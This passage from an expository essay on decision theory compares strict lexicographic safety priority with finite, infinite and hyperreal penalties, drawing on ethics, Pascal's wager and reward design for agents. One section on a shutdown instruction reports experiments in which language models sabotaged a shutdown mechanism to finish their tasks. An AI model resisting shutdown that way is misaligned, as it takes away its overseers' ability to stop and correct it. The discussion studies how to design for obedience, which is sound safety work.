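From the red square, the agent takes the larger reward only because both routes carry exactly the same risk. If the risk of leaving one square were 0.1000001 instead of 0.1, the agent could give up 99 units of reward to avoid an extra risk of one in ten million. The same ranking puts A, which has a payoff of 5, above a strategy with a payoff of a trillion that is less safe by one part in a trillion.

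Exact ties are easy to arrange in a small diagram, but in most real problems safety depends on many continuous quantities, so two different plans will hardly ever have the same probability of failure. The second number then rarely affects the ranking, and the lexicographic order gives nearly the same advice as Roy's safety-first criterion, which ignores payoffs.

Having to estimate failure probabilities adds to the problem. Suppose an analyst simulates A and C 10,000 times each. Both have a true failure probability of 0.001, so each will fail 10 times on average, but the two counts will be equal in only about 9 per cent of tests. In the rest, one strategy will look safer by chance. A strict lexicographic ranking of the estimates will therefore put A above C in about 45 per cent of all tests, even though C is equally safe and pays more. D, which is slightly more dangerous than A, will look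 safer than A in more than a third of tests.

The priority on safety also affects how an agent spends its effort. Time spent improving performance could usually go into making failure slightly less likely. The agent should choose the safety work whenever it lowers the risk at all, so payoffs matter only when the risk can't be reduced any further.

Ties are common when many strategies carry no risk. In Shakerinava and colleagues' path-planning problem, every path that stays outside the unsafe region has zero risk, so the agent can choose the shortest of them. A priority rule can work well here. But the risk is usually zero only because the model is simplified. A more detailed model of the same terrain might give each path a tiny and slightly different risk, and the agent would then choose a path based on differences the designer had left out as negligible.

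Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where objectives "cannot be traded off", and that such settings may be less common in practice. The objection from ties shows that someone who wants performance to matter in ordinary decisions has little reason to choose this ranking, but it does not show that the ranking is incoherent.

### Absolute priorities under risk in ethics

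Moral philosophers have argued about the same difficulty, because some moral theories contain prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised it with a case in which a skier is about to cause several deaths, perhaps without meaning to, and shooting the skier would save the others. Suppose it is absolutely forbidden to kill someone who poses a threat by accident, but not someone who does so on purpose. How confident must the shooter be that the skier intends the harm?

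Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the problem to any view on which one consideration outweighs every quantity of another, and considered three policies:

- Zero tolerance: any positive probability of violating the higher consideration outweighs every lesser benefit.
- Maximal tolerance: only a certain violation has this effect, and a large enough benefit can justify any lower probability.
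- A risk threshold: the priority applies above some probability t, and benefits can justify risks below it.

Huemer considers the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. With zero tolerance for the risk of punishing an innocent person, courts could never convict anyone, since guilt is never completely certain. With maximal tolerance, the prohibition would apply only when the defendant's innocence was certain, which it almost never is.

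A threshold leads to a different problem. Suppose the threshold t is 5 per cent and two defendants each have a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of each other. The risk from each conviction is below the threshold, but convicting both carries a 7.84 per cent chance of punishing at least one innocent person, which is above it. Two acts that are each permissible, whether or not the other takes place, are therefore impermissible as a pair. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

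The reverse can happen when the priority favours an act. Suppose that creating an artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief, and that a donor could support two artists for $10,000 each. If each gift has slightly less than probability t of leading to a masterpiece, making either gift alone is a mistake, but making both is required.

The lexicographic ranking of strategies is a form of zero tolerance, so it has no threshold and avoids both paradoxes. It also escapes part of Huemer's complaint about zero tolerance. An absolute prohibition on risk could forbid every available action, but a ranking of finitely many options always has a best one. The ranking also doesn't always recommend inaction, since a hospital that never operates would lose patients too. It can still be criticized as too demanding, because it lets no benefit justify any avoidable increase in risk.

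#### Replies that keep a threshold

A defender of thresholds can apply them to whole sequences of acts, so that the second conviction would be wrong once the first has happened. Evaluating strategies already works this way, since a strategy is a complete plan. Huemer replies that the result is absurd for large institutions. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one-thousandth of the threshold t, or 0.005 per cent if t is 5 per cent. If each conviction carries that much risk, the combined risk passes 5 per cent at the 1,026th conviction, and a large country would soon have to stop punishing anyone. If each juror counted only the risks from their own past cases, jurors in the same trial could need different standards of proof.

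The threshold could instead limit the risk to each individual. A court system would then be acceptable even if it was almost certain to punish somebody wrongly, as long as no particular person faced too high a risk. In Huemer's counterexample, the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 per cent.

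Another reply appeals to the doctrine of double effect, which absolutely forbids intentional harm to the innocent but sometimes allows harm that is a foreseen side effect. This reply relies on people usually knowing what they intend. But they can intentionally harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent, so the question of how much uncertainty to allow remains. The reply is also of little use for risks such as bankruptcy, which nobody intends.

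#### Ignoring the smallest risks

Many defenders of absolute priorities would ignore sufficiently improbable violations. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists many philosophers who take this approach, going back to Shelly Kagan in 1989. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) combines it with lexicographic utilities. The more important consideration keeps its priority when a violation is probable enough to count, and otherwise the choice can depend on ordinary benefits.

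A probability cut-off is a problem because the size of a risk depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Strategy A fails with probability 0.001 over a year. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, an analyst who lists failure as a single outcome must take it into account. An analyst who lists the same strategy's failure separately for each day of the year has 365 outcomes, each with a probability of about 0.0000027, and could ignore all of them.

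In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable. A crash on a short drive with a sober driver and working brakes would call for a special explanation, so the driver may ignore the risk. Sorting the possible crashes by the minute in which they occur does not make each of them more abnormal. This deals with the worst of the problem, but it has a surprising consequence. If someone picks a pill at random from a billion, one of which is poisoned, choosing the poisoned pill needs no special explanation. The risk therefore can't be ignored, however large the pile, and with strict priority it outweighs any ordinary benefit of taking a pill.

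#### Absolutism with a single number

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* is more conservative and defends absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory. One way to do this is to limit how bad minor harms can be in total. Suppose one headache has a value of −1, a second adds −1/2, a third −1/4 and so on, so the total never reaches −2. If a death has a value of −200, no number of headaches is as bad as even a 1 per cent chance of death. If the chance of death is below 1 per cent, enough headaches can be worse.

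This gives a threshold while satisfying every axiom, including continuity. It resembles the bounded formula V = s + 0.001 × u/(1 + u), under which payoffs can make up only for small losses of safety. The drawback is that the value of relieving one person's headache depends on how many other people have one. Sparing a million people a headache is worth almost nothing if a billion others will still have one. That seems wrong for people's pain but more plausible for a firm's profits, where the first million pounds may well matter more than the hundredth million.

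Huemer would give up absolute priority instead. If a violation that is certain to happen has a finite weight W, one with probability p has weight p·W. Rights and justice can still be very important, but enough ordinary good can in principle outweigh them. For strategies, this is the penalty formula, with M in place of W. Huemer sees no evidence that favours an absolute priority over a very large finite weight. Lee-Stronach's later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, resists so general a conclusion. It separates several types of theory that the debate had treated as one and proves different possibility and impossibility results for them.

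### Is continuity a demand of rationality?

Hausner's lists can describe a reasonable agent only if rationality doesn't require the continuity axiom. McCarthy and colleagues think the case for the axiom is weak, and note that writers often present it as a "merely technical" condition that simplifies the mathematics. They cite a common counterexample in which it seems at least permissible to prefer a comfortable status quo to any gamble between an extra dollar and being tortured to death, however unlikely the torture.

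The same idea applies to a second version of continuity. This version requires that if every mixture of X and Y with some chance of X is better than Z, then Y is at least as good as Z. Let X be the status quo, Y torture, and Z torture plus a dollar. Someone might prefer any chance of escaping torture to the extra dollar. The axiom then implies that torture is at least as good as torture plus a dollar, which is false for anyone who values the dollar.

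The usual defence is that people will cross a street for a $10 bill. This is relevant to what they ought to do only if their ordinary behaviour is reasonable. For small personal risks, it is hard to deny that it is, because someone who thought taking such risks was unreasonable could hardly justify leaving the house.

The intuition behind the torture example has its own weakness, because people can imagine a risk of one in a thousand much more easily than one in a billion billion. The axiom only requires the agent to accept the gamble at some positive probability, which may be lower than any the agent has considered, so a firm refusal at one in a thousand is no evidence that the agent would refuse at every probability.

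McCarthy and colleagues add an argument from incomplete preferences. When a ranking satisfies strong independence, the two versions of continuity together imply that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, the agent can also compare X with Z. But someone may be unable to rank A against B because the value of failure is unclear. A strategy as safe as A that pays as much as B is better than either, so the person can compare it with both. The two versions of continuity would then require the person to be able to compare A with B. With a slightly stronger form of one of them, every pair must be comparable. Continuity is supposed to be a technical condition, but it would then settle the substantive question of whether a rational agent may leave some options unranked.

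The idea that irrational preferences expose an agent to a sure loss through a series of trades does not support continuity. Preferences that fit Hausner's lists are complete and transitive, so a series of trades that the agent ranks as improvements cannot leave it worse off. An agent that maximises safety first and payoff second also treats mixtures as consistently as one that maximises a single expected utility, because both satisfy independence.

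Observing the agent's choices also cannot show whether it gives safety absolute priority or merely values it very highly. For any finite set of strategies, some finite penalty produces the same ranking as the lexicographic order. M = 50,000 was enough for A, B, C and D. A choice between strategies with a smaller difference in risk would test a penalty of that size, but a larger penalty would fit that choice too.

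## Infinite penalties and vetoes

No finite penalty can enforce safety priority when safety levels may be arbitrarily close, so it is tempting to give failure a value of −∞. This makes matters worse. Under the usual rules for infinity, any positive multiple of −∞ is still −∞, and adding a finite payoff changes nothing. A strategy with any chance of failure therefore scores

V = s·u − (1 − s)·∞ = −∞.

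A, B, C and D all get this score, and so does a strategy that fails 99 per cent of the time. The evaluation no longer puts safety first, because a 1 per cent risk ties with a 99 per cent risk. It doesn't respond to performance either, since C is as safe as A and has a higher payoff, yet the two tie.

If we count zero times infinity as zero, an infinite penalty for failure gives finite scores only to strategies with no risk. It therefore satisfies the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, which requires every risk-free option to rank above every risky one. But it violates independence, because a sure 10 ranks above a sure 5, yet the two tie once each is mixed with the same small chance of failure. Without independence, preferring no risk to some risk does not imply preferring less risk to more.

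### The same collapse in Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should wager for God by living in a way that fosters belief. He reasoned that salvation is infinitely good, so even a small chance of it has infinite expected utility, while wagering against God has only finite expected utility.

*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) shows that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Someone could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who goes for a beer instead has some chance of ending up wagering for God. Every action then has infinite expected utility, and the theory gives no reason to choose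 one over another.

An infinite penalty can make a small risk count as much as a large one. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent should give zero probability only to contradictions. An operator who follows this advice must give every reactor some chance of a meltdown. If the operator also values a meltdown at −∞, every reactor has an expected value of −∞, and the operator has no reason to prefer a well-maintained reactor to one that is already on fire.

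Hájek considers a repair by the philosopher George Schlesinger, who would break ties by choosing the action with the highest probability of salvation. The equivalent rule here is to choose the strategy least likely to fail. This restores the priority of safety, but it is Roy's safety-first criterion added as a separate rule, and the infinite penalty contributes nothing to the ranking.

Expected utility also cannot rank some gambles that mix infinitely good and infinitely bad outcomes. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, compare a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of ∞ and a 10 per cent chance of −∞ with a gamble with these probabilities reversed. The first is plainly better, but neither has an expected utility, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

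### Penalties on individual actions

An infinite penalty does work when it applies to individual actions known to be forbidden and doesn't have to be averaged with anything. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies this case in a small simulated world, where an artificial agent earns a reward for its own task and a reward of 3 for bringing water to a thirsty person. Letting a request pass its deadline counts as harm.

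Suppose first that causing harm costs the agent a finite penalty c. When a request is about to expire, the agent compares the reward for its own task, minus c, with the 3 it would earn by helping. It prefers to cause harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. Balogh checked five penalties:

| Penalty for harm | Own-task reward above which the agent prefers harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
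| 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 103 |
| 1000 | 1003 |

Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small positive factor also fails, because a large enough one-off reward still makes harm worthwhile. In Balogh's world, the reward must exceed about 36 when the factor is 0.5, about 3,391 when it is 0.01, and about 34 million when it is one in a million.

Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation removes the incentive to commit one for a large reward. But *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a violation would then raise a negative reward to zero, and that two violations would count the same as one. The agent it describes instead keeps separate estimates of violations and reward, and compares violations first.

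### When a veto is necessary

Balogh's Proposition 1 covers all such adjustments. An agent has a finite list of actions, at least one of which is permitted. Each action has a value to the agent, leaving aside whether it is permitted. A rule adjusts these values, and the agent takes the action with the highest adjusted value. The proposition determines which rules guarantee that the agent takes a permitted action. A tie between a permitted and a forbidden action counts as a failure.

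In general, every adjusted value a forbidden action could have must be lower than every adjusted value the best permitted action could have. The possible payoffs determine what this requires.

Suppose that each action can have any real value, regardless of the values of the others, and that the rule doesn't change the values of permitted actions. Then the guarantee holds only if every forbidden action gets −∞, which amounts to a veto. If the rule gave a forbidden action some finite value v, the permitted actions might all be worth v − 1, and the agent would then choose a forbidden one.

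If all payoffs lie between −K and K, any finite penalty greater than 2K is enough to guarantee a permitted choice. In the worst case, every permitted action is worth −K and a forbidden one is worth K. A penalty of c reduces the forbidden action's value to K − c, which is below −K exactly when c > 2K. With payoffs between −10 and 10, a penalty of 20 can produce a tie, but any larger penalty prevents one.

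With unbounded payoffs, the agent can still avoid infinite values if the rule also changes the values of permitted actions. Balogh uses the function

σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

which rises with t but always stays between 0 and 1. A forbidden action worth t gets σ(t), and a permitted one gets 1 + σ(t). Permitted actions worth 5 and 7 then score about 1.9933 and 1.9991, while a forbidden action worth a million scores just under 1. Every permitted action beats every forbidden one, and permitted actions keep their order.

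All three methods lead to the same choices when their conditions hold, apart from how the agent breaks ties among permitted actions. On a computer, however, rounding can make them behave differently. In standard double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, a forbidden action worth 40 and a permitted one worth −40 both round to 1 under Balogh's function. A veto avoids this problem because it removes the forbidden action from the list of options.

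### Knowing what to permit

A veto prevents avoidable harm only if it also rules out actions that leave only harmful options later. In one of Balogh's examples, the water is poisoned and the agent has two steps left to help. Working on its own task for one step harms nobody immediately, but it leaves only harmful options at the next step, so the agent has to replace the water now. In one test, an agent whose veto covered only immediate harm waited and then caused harm that it could have avoided.

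Balogh therefore grades each action by the worst harm that could follow if the agent chooses well afterwards. These grades depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If no action meets the standard for permission, the agent may take only the least harmful ones. Without this rule, every available action would get −∞, and the agent would again have no way to choose among them.

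### Why permission is easier than risk

Permission has only two levels, so the counting argument does not apply. Balogh's function places forbidden actions between 0 and 1 and permitted ones between 1 and 2, so payoffs can still affect the ranking within each level. The three safety levels of A, B, C and D got their own intervals in the same way, but a continuous range of risks has too many levels for each to have its own interval.

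By the same calculation as Kirk's bound of 2ū/p*, a penalty on violations must exceed 2K divided by the difference between the two actions' probabilities of breaking the rule. If one action certainly breaks the rule and the other certainly doesn't, the bound is Balogh's 2K. If the difference can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is enough.

*Endogenous games with goals* (Turrini, 2018) studies agents that always prefer an outcome that achieves their goal, whatever the other payoffs. A finite bonus for achieving the goal can reproduce this preference among guaranteed outcomes, but Turrini notes that the size of the bonus also determines how much risk the agent will accept. The bonus can therefore fail to represent the agent's priority when the agent chooses between gambles.

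For example, suppose payoffs range from 0 to 5 and the bonus for achieving the goal is 6. Achieving the goal with a payoff of 0 scores 6, which beats missing the goal with a payoff of 5. But a coin toss between achieving the goal and missing it, with a payoff of 0 either way, has an expected score of only 3. The agent would therefore choose missing the goal with a sure payoff of 5 over the coin toss, whereas an agent that gave the goal strict priority would toss the coin.

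A cut-off turns a continuous risk into a yes-or-no permission. If a firm permits only strategies with a safety level of at least 0.9985, it vetoes B and permits A, C and D. If it then compares payoffs, it selects D, although A and C are safer. This may be a sensible rule, but it gives up safety priority among the permitted strategies. A cut-off at zero risk would keep that priority, but in most real problems it would leave no strategies to choose from.

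### Numbers larger than every real number

The symbol ∞ fails as a penalty because halving it or adding to it has no effect. Some number systems contain infinite numbers that, like ordinary numbers, change when halved or added to.

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other positive number. If avoiding failure and gaining a dollar both have positive real values, some number of dollars is worth more than avoiding failure. Strict priority therefore requires a number system without this property, and mathematicians have built two well-known ones.

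- Hyperreal numbers come from endless sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5, while 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, because its terms eventually exceed any given real number. A technical rule determines when two sequences represent the same number.
- Surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s, come in stages. Each new number lies between a left set and a right set of earlier numbers. With both sets empty, the result is 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, it is 1. After infinitely many stages, one can put 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on on the left and nothing on the right, which gives an infinite number called ω.

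Both systems include all the real numbers and allow addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero, so ω/2 is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is 0. Both also contain infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. *Using Participants' Utility Functions to Compare Versions of Differential Privacy* (2023) uses hyperreal utilities to model high-stakes outcomes in privacy decisions.

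These numbers repair Pascal's argument against Hájek's objection. If salvation is worth ω, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God gives only about half the expected utility of wagering for God outright. For safety, we can write

V = u − ω(1 − s).

| Strategy | s | u | V if failure is worth −∞ | V = u − ω(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 5 | −∞ | 5 − 0.001ω |
| B | 0.99 | 10 | −∞ | 10 − 0.01ω |
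| C | 0.999 | 7 | −∞ | 7 − 0.001ω |
| D | 0.9989 | 10 | −∞ | 10 − 0.0011ω |

A scores higher than D by 0.0001ω − 5, which is positive because ω is greater than 50,000. A and C have equal infinite parts, so C scores higher than A by 2. The order is C, A, D, B, as the lexicographic rule requires, and a 1 per cent risk now ranks above a 99 per cent risk. Replacing u with s·u makes V an expected utility and leaves the ranking unchanged.

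This does not contradict the impossibility result, because V is no longer a real number. We compare two scores by their multiples of ω first, and by their finite parts only if those multiples are equal. The score 5 − 0.001ω therefore contains the same information as the list (−0.001, 5).

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove that any space of values fits inside a number system of series with real coefficients, provided we can add the values, multiply them by real numbers and put them in a complete order that respects both operations. Two series are compared by the first coefficient on which they differ. Hausner's theorem represents preferences by lists, and such number systems let us treat those lists as single numbers.

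### Infinitesimal risks

Infinite utilities also allow a modified version of the continuity axiom. Suppose failure is worth −ω and an agent compares a sure 5 with a gamble that pays 10 but fails with probability p. The two are equally good when

p = 5/(ω + 10).

This probability is infinitesimal. The agent refuses the gamble at every positive real probability of failure, as strict priority requires, but some mixture is still exactly as good as the sure 5. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proves a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that allows infinitesimal probabilities in the continuity axiom, and Chen and Rubio prove a version for surreal numbers.

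But if strategies can carry infinitesimal risks, V no longer guarantees that safety comes first. A strategy that pays 7 and fails with probability 1/ω scores 7 − 1 = 6, which beats a completely safe payoff of 5. Raising the penalty to ω² puts the safe strategy back ahead, but, as with finite penalties, a smaller risk reverses the ranking again, since a strategy that pays 7 with a risk of 1/ω² also scores 6.

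The two-entry list does not have this problem. The risky strategy's list is (−1/ω, 7) and the safe one's is (0, 5), so the safe strategy ranks higher because its first entry is larger. Hájek makes the corresponding point about salvation and concludes that the lexicographic and surreal versions of the wager are not equivalent. Chen and Rubio acknowledge that their theory cannot represent an agent whose priority holds for any infinitesimal difference in probability, however small. For ordinary strategies, whose failure probabilities are real numbers, the list and V give the same ranking.

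The formula also relies on finite payoffs, because a payoff of ω would outweigh any difference in risk. Some infinite payoffs are too small to change the ranking here. The St Petersburg gamble is a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that a hyperreal method values it at about log₂ ω, which is infinite but smaller than even 0.0001ω. Adding the gamble to D's payoff would therefore not put D ahead of A.

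### Are infinite values needed?

In Chen and Rubio's example of what infinite numbers add, Theresa gives the god Odin a probability of 0.6 and the god Ra a probability of 0.4. Each offers an afterlife that she values at the infinite number ω. Wagering for Odin has an advantage of 0.2ω, so no amount of money could persuade her to wager for Ra. If she valued the afterlife at a finite n, the advantage would be 0.2n, and a large enough payment would outweigh it. If her two probabilities also differed by only 1/n, the advantage would be one unit of utility, and a payment worth slightly more than that would be enough.

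Theresa's attitude is consistent, but this does not show that anyone ought to share it. One reason to consider infinite values comes from an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* discusses. If utilities had no upper limit, then however small the chance of winning a gamble, some prize would make it better than a long and happy life. Aumann concluded that utilities should be bounded. The paper argues that one could instead give the long and happy life an infinite utility, so that no chance of an ordinary prize outweighs it.

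Either answer can support a veto. If Aumann is right and payoffs lie between −K and K, a penalty above 2K is enough to enforce a yes-or-no prohibition. But if the difference in risk can be arbitrarily small, only an infinite penalty or a list gives safety strict priority, even with bounded payoffs.

### A shutdown instruction

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies these ideas to a robot that should shut down when a person tells it to and otherwise do its tasks well. The paper cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

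In one model of shutdown, the robot's utility is the value of its work plus a bonus γ for obeying the shutdown instruction. The bonus must exceed the most the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose each task is worth up to 10. A bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three tasks could be worth 30, and the robot would do better to ignore the instruction. The bonus has to grow with the number of tasks, and that number may have no limit.

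Setting γ = ∞ ensures obedience but gives the robot no reason to choose the better of two obedient plans. If the instruction is to keep working, an obedient plan worth 7 and one worth 5 both have infinite utility. Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a two-entry list. The first entry is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. The robot always obeys, and among obedient plans it chooses the most valuable. Replacing ∞ with ω would work too, since ω + 7 is greater than ω + 5.

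This example does not establish the claim in the paper's title that AI safety requires non-Archimedean utilities. Obedience has only two levels, so Balogh's function can represent the same ranking with real numbers. An obedient plan worth v scores 1 + σ(v), and a disobedient one scores σ(v). This works for any number of tasks, but the score of several tasks is no longer the sum of their separate scores. The robot needs infinite values or lists if it must add up unlimited task values without compressing them, or if it must give strict priority to obedience when its plans' chances of obeying vary continuously.

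Benavoli and colleagues recognise that priorities are harder to apply to uncertain outcomes. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider a shutdown instruction more manageable because its meaning is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over when the autopilot switches off. But a shutdown mechanism can also fail, and if plans differ even slightly in the chance of that, the usefulness of the robot's tasks will again rarely affect its choice.

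## Finite penalties that grow without limit

An infinite penalty gives every risky strategy the same score, and numbers such as ω are no longer real. A more familiar approach keeps the penalty finite and raises it step by step. The factor s in front of u in the penalty formula complicates the algebra without changing the argument, so we can use the simpler evaluation

V_M = u − M(1 − s).

Each V_M is an ordinary continuous evaluation, so none can put safety first when safety and performance vary freely. But as M grows through 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, the sequence might still achieve something that no single V_M does.

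### One penalty for each pair, or one for all

Take a strategy with safety level s and performance u, and a less safe one with safety level t and performance w. V_M ranks the safer one higher exactly when

M > (w − u)/(s − t).

The running example has four pairs in which the safer strategy performs worse.

| Pair | Payoff given up | Gap in safety | M must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 3 | 0.009 | 333 |
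| A over B | 5 | 0.009 | 556 |
| C over D | 3 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| A over D | 5 | 0.0001 | 50,000 |

Every such threshold is finite, and equally safe strategies rank by performance at every M. The ranking of any two strategies therefore matches the lexicographic order once M is large enough for that pair.

A large enough M puts any given pair of strategies in the right order, but there may be no M that does so for all pairs at once. For any M above 1,000, a strategy with a payoff of 10 and a safety level of 0.999 − 1/M has a payoff 5 higher than A's and a penalty only 1 higher, so it ranks above A even though it is less safe. If such a strategy is available for every M, some pair is in the wrong order however large M is.

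The claim that a large enough penalty always puts safety first is ambiguous, because its meaning depends on the order of its quantifiers. It is true that for every pair of strategies, some penalty M ranks the safer one first, but no single M does this for every pair. Safety priority requires a single M that works for all pairs, because an evaluation is one function with one M.

An analyst who already has a finite list of strategies can choose a penalty M above the highest threshold, but a designer who has to fix M before seeing the strategies can't.

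Taking the limit of the scores doesn't help either. As M grows, the score of every risky strategy falls without bound. Dividing V_M by M keeps the scores finite and leaves the ranking unchanged at each M, but the divided score, u/M − (1 − s), converges to s − 1, which doesn't depend on performance. C and A therefore tie in the limit, even though C ranks above A at every M.

Kirk also uses growing penalties, but applies them to a weighted sum of failure probabilities over all horizons,

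L = Σ (1 − P(T > n))/2ⁿ.

According to Kirk's Lemma 1, a strategy whose L is lower than another's by at least Δ has the higher penalised payoff once M is large enough. If payoffs in each period lie between −ū and ū and the discount factor is δ, any M above 2ū/((1 − δ)Δ) is large enough.

However, these penalties do not lead to Kirk's own ranking. Kirk ranks a strategy that is certain to fail eventually, with survival probabilities of 0.99, 0.495, 0.2475 and so on, above one that survives the first period with probability 0.98 and is safe from then on. The first strategy has an L of 0.34 and the second has an L of 0.02, so large penalties make the second rank higher. The same mismatch affects Kirk's claim about the limits of equilibria.

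### The smallest penalty that ranks everything

One M can rank all strategies correctly if differences in safety cannot be arbitrarily small. Let g be the smallest gap between two different safety levels, and let R be the range of payoffs, the highest minus the lowest. By the same reasoning as in Kirk's bound of 2ū/p*, the safer strategy always ranks higher if

M > R/g.

A smaller M may be enough when safety and payoffs are related. But if the lowest payoff is available at one safety level and the highest at a level exactly g below it, M has to exceed R/g. This happens in the running example, where A has the lowest payoff, D has one of the highest, and their safety levels are the closest together. R is 5 and g is 0.0001, so M has to exceed 50,000. Balogh's bound of 2K for vetoes is the case where g = 1 and payoffs run from −K to K.

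Because safety levels must be at least g apart, there can be at most 1/g + 1 of them, unlike the continuum of levels in the impossibility result. Having finitely many levels is not enough by itself, because R must also be finite.

Rounding safety estimates creates a smallest gap between them, but fine rounding still requires a large penalty M. If analysts record safety to six decimal places and payoffs run from 0 to 10, M has to exceed 10 million. At fifteen decimal places, it has to exceed 10¹⁶. A strategy that fails half the time then scores about −5 × 10¹⁵. Standard double-precision numbers of that size are 1 apart, so a computer would lose any smaller difference in payoff.

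When there is no smallest gap, a finite penalty M still guarantees that no strategy can outrank one that is safer by more than R/M. With R = 5, a penalty of 1,000 puts safety first for gaps above 0.005, and a penalty of 50,000 does so for gaps above 0.0001.

### Choosing the best strategy

The penalty needed to select the lexicographically best strategy can be smaller than the penalty needed to rank all the strategies lexicographically. In the running example, C ranks first once M passes 30,000, but D still ranks above A until M reaches 50,000.

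The difference is larger when the agent can randomise. No M ranks all the mixtures of A, B, C and D correctly. But under the original penalty formula, which uses s·u in place of u, a mixture's score is the average of the scores of the strategies in it, so no mixture can beat the best unmixed strategy. C beats the other three whenever M exceeds 29,960, so any such M also makes C the best choice when mixtures are allowed.

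With other sets of options, there may be no finite M that selects the lexicographically best strategy, but the selected strategies still converge to it as M grows if the set is compact. A set of points (s, u) is compact if it is bounded and contains every point that its members approach. Let s* be the highest attainable safety level and u* the highest performance at that level. Let (s_M, u_M) be a point that maximises V_M.

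1. The maximiser scores at least as high as (s*, u*), so u_M − M(1 − s_M) ≥ u* − M(1 − s*).
2. Rearranging gives u_M − u* ≥ M(s* − s_M). The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the maximiser performs at least as well as the lexicographic best at every M.
3. Dividing by M gives s* − s_M ≤ R/M. As M grows, the loss of safety shrinks to zero.
4. Suppose that the maximisers for some sequence of growing penalties approach a point. That point is in the set, because the set is compact. Its safety level is s* by step 3, and its performance is at least u* by step 2. Since no point with safety s* performs better than u*, it must be (s*, u*).
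5. In a compact set, any sequence that did not converge to (s*, u*) would have a subsequence approaching some other point, which step 4 rules out. So the maximisers converge to the lexicographic best.

*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) includes a theorem that, with two criteria, giving more weight to one can never worsen the result on that criterion or improve it on the other. Each increase in M therefore leaves the chosen strategy at least as safe as before and its performance no better.

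Without compactness, raising the penalty M may not lead to the lexicographically best strategy. Suppose a firm earns 1 at any positive risk of bankruptcy but can eliminate the risk only by closing down and earning nothing. Closing is lexicographically best. But at penalty M, a risk of 1/(2M) scores 1/2, which beats the score of 0 for closing, and smaller positive risks score higher. No strategy maximises V_M, because the score keeps rising as the risk shrinks towards zero, and the outcome approaches a payoff of 1 with no risk, which the firm cannot achieve.

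### A limit that no penalty reaches

The disc s² + u² ≤ 1 shows how the maximisers can converge without ever arriving. It is an abstract example, since s runs from −1 to 1 and is not a probability. The lexicographic best is the rightmost point, (1, 0). V_M has its maximum at

s = M/√(M² + 1), u = 1/√(M² + 1).

| M | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| 10 | 0.9950 | 0.0995 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.0100 |
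| 1,000 | 0.9999995 | 0.0010 |

Because the disc is round at its rightmost point, (1, 0), moving a small distance θ from there along the edge gains about θ in performance and loses only about θ²/2 in safety. The gain per unit of safety lost is therefore about 2/θ. For any finite penalty M, this ratio exceeds M when θ is small enough.

Suppose we replace the disc with the square |s| + |u| ≤ 1, which has a corner at (1, 0). Moving away from the corner gains at most one unit of performance for each unit of safety lost, so the optimum is exactly (1, 0) for any M above 1.

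The trade-off between risk and payoff can be curved in ordinary decisions too. Suppose a firm that puts a fraction x of its capital at risk earns 10x and goes bankrupt with probability 0.01x². Safety priority requires x = 0. The penalised score, 10x − 0.01M·x², is highest at x = 500/M when M is at least 500. At M = 50,000, the firm still risks 1 per cent of its capital, earns 0.1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of bankruptcy. This strategy is very close to the lexicographic best on both criteria, which is good enough for many purposes.

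### When finite weights suffice

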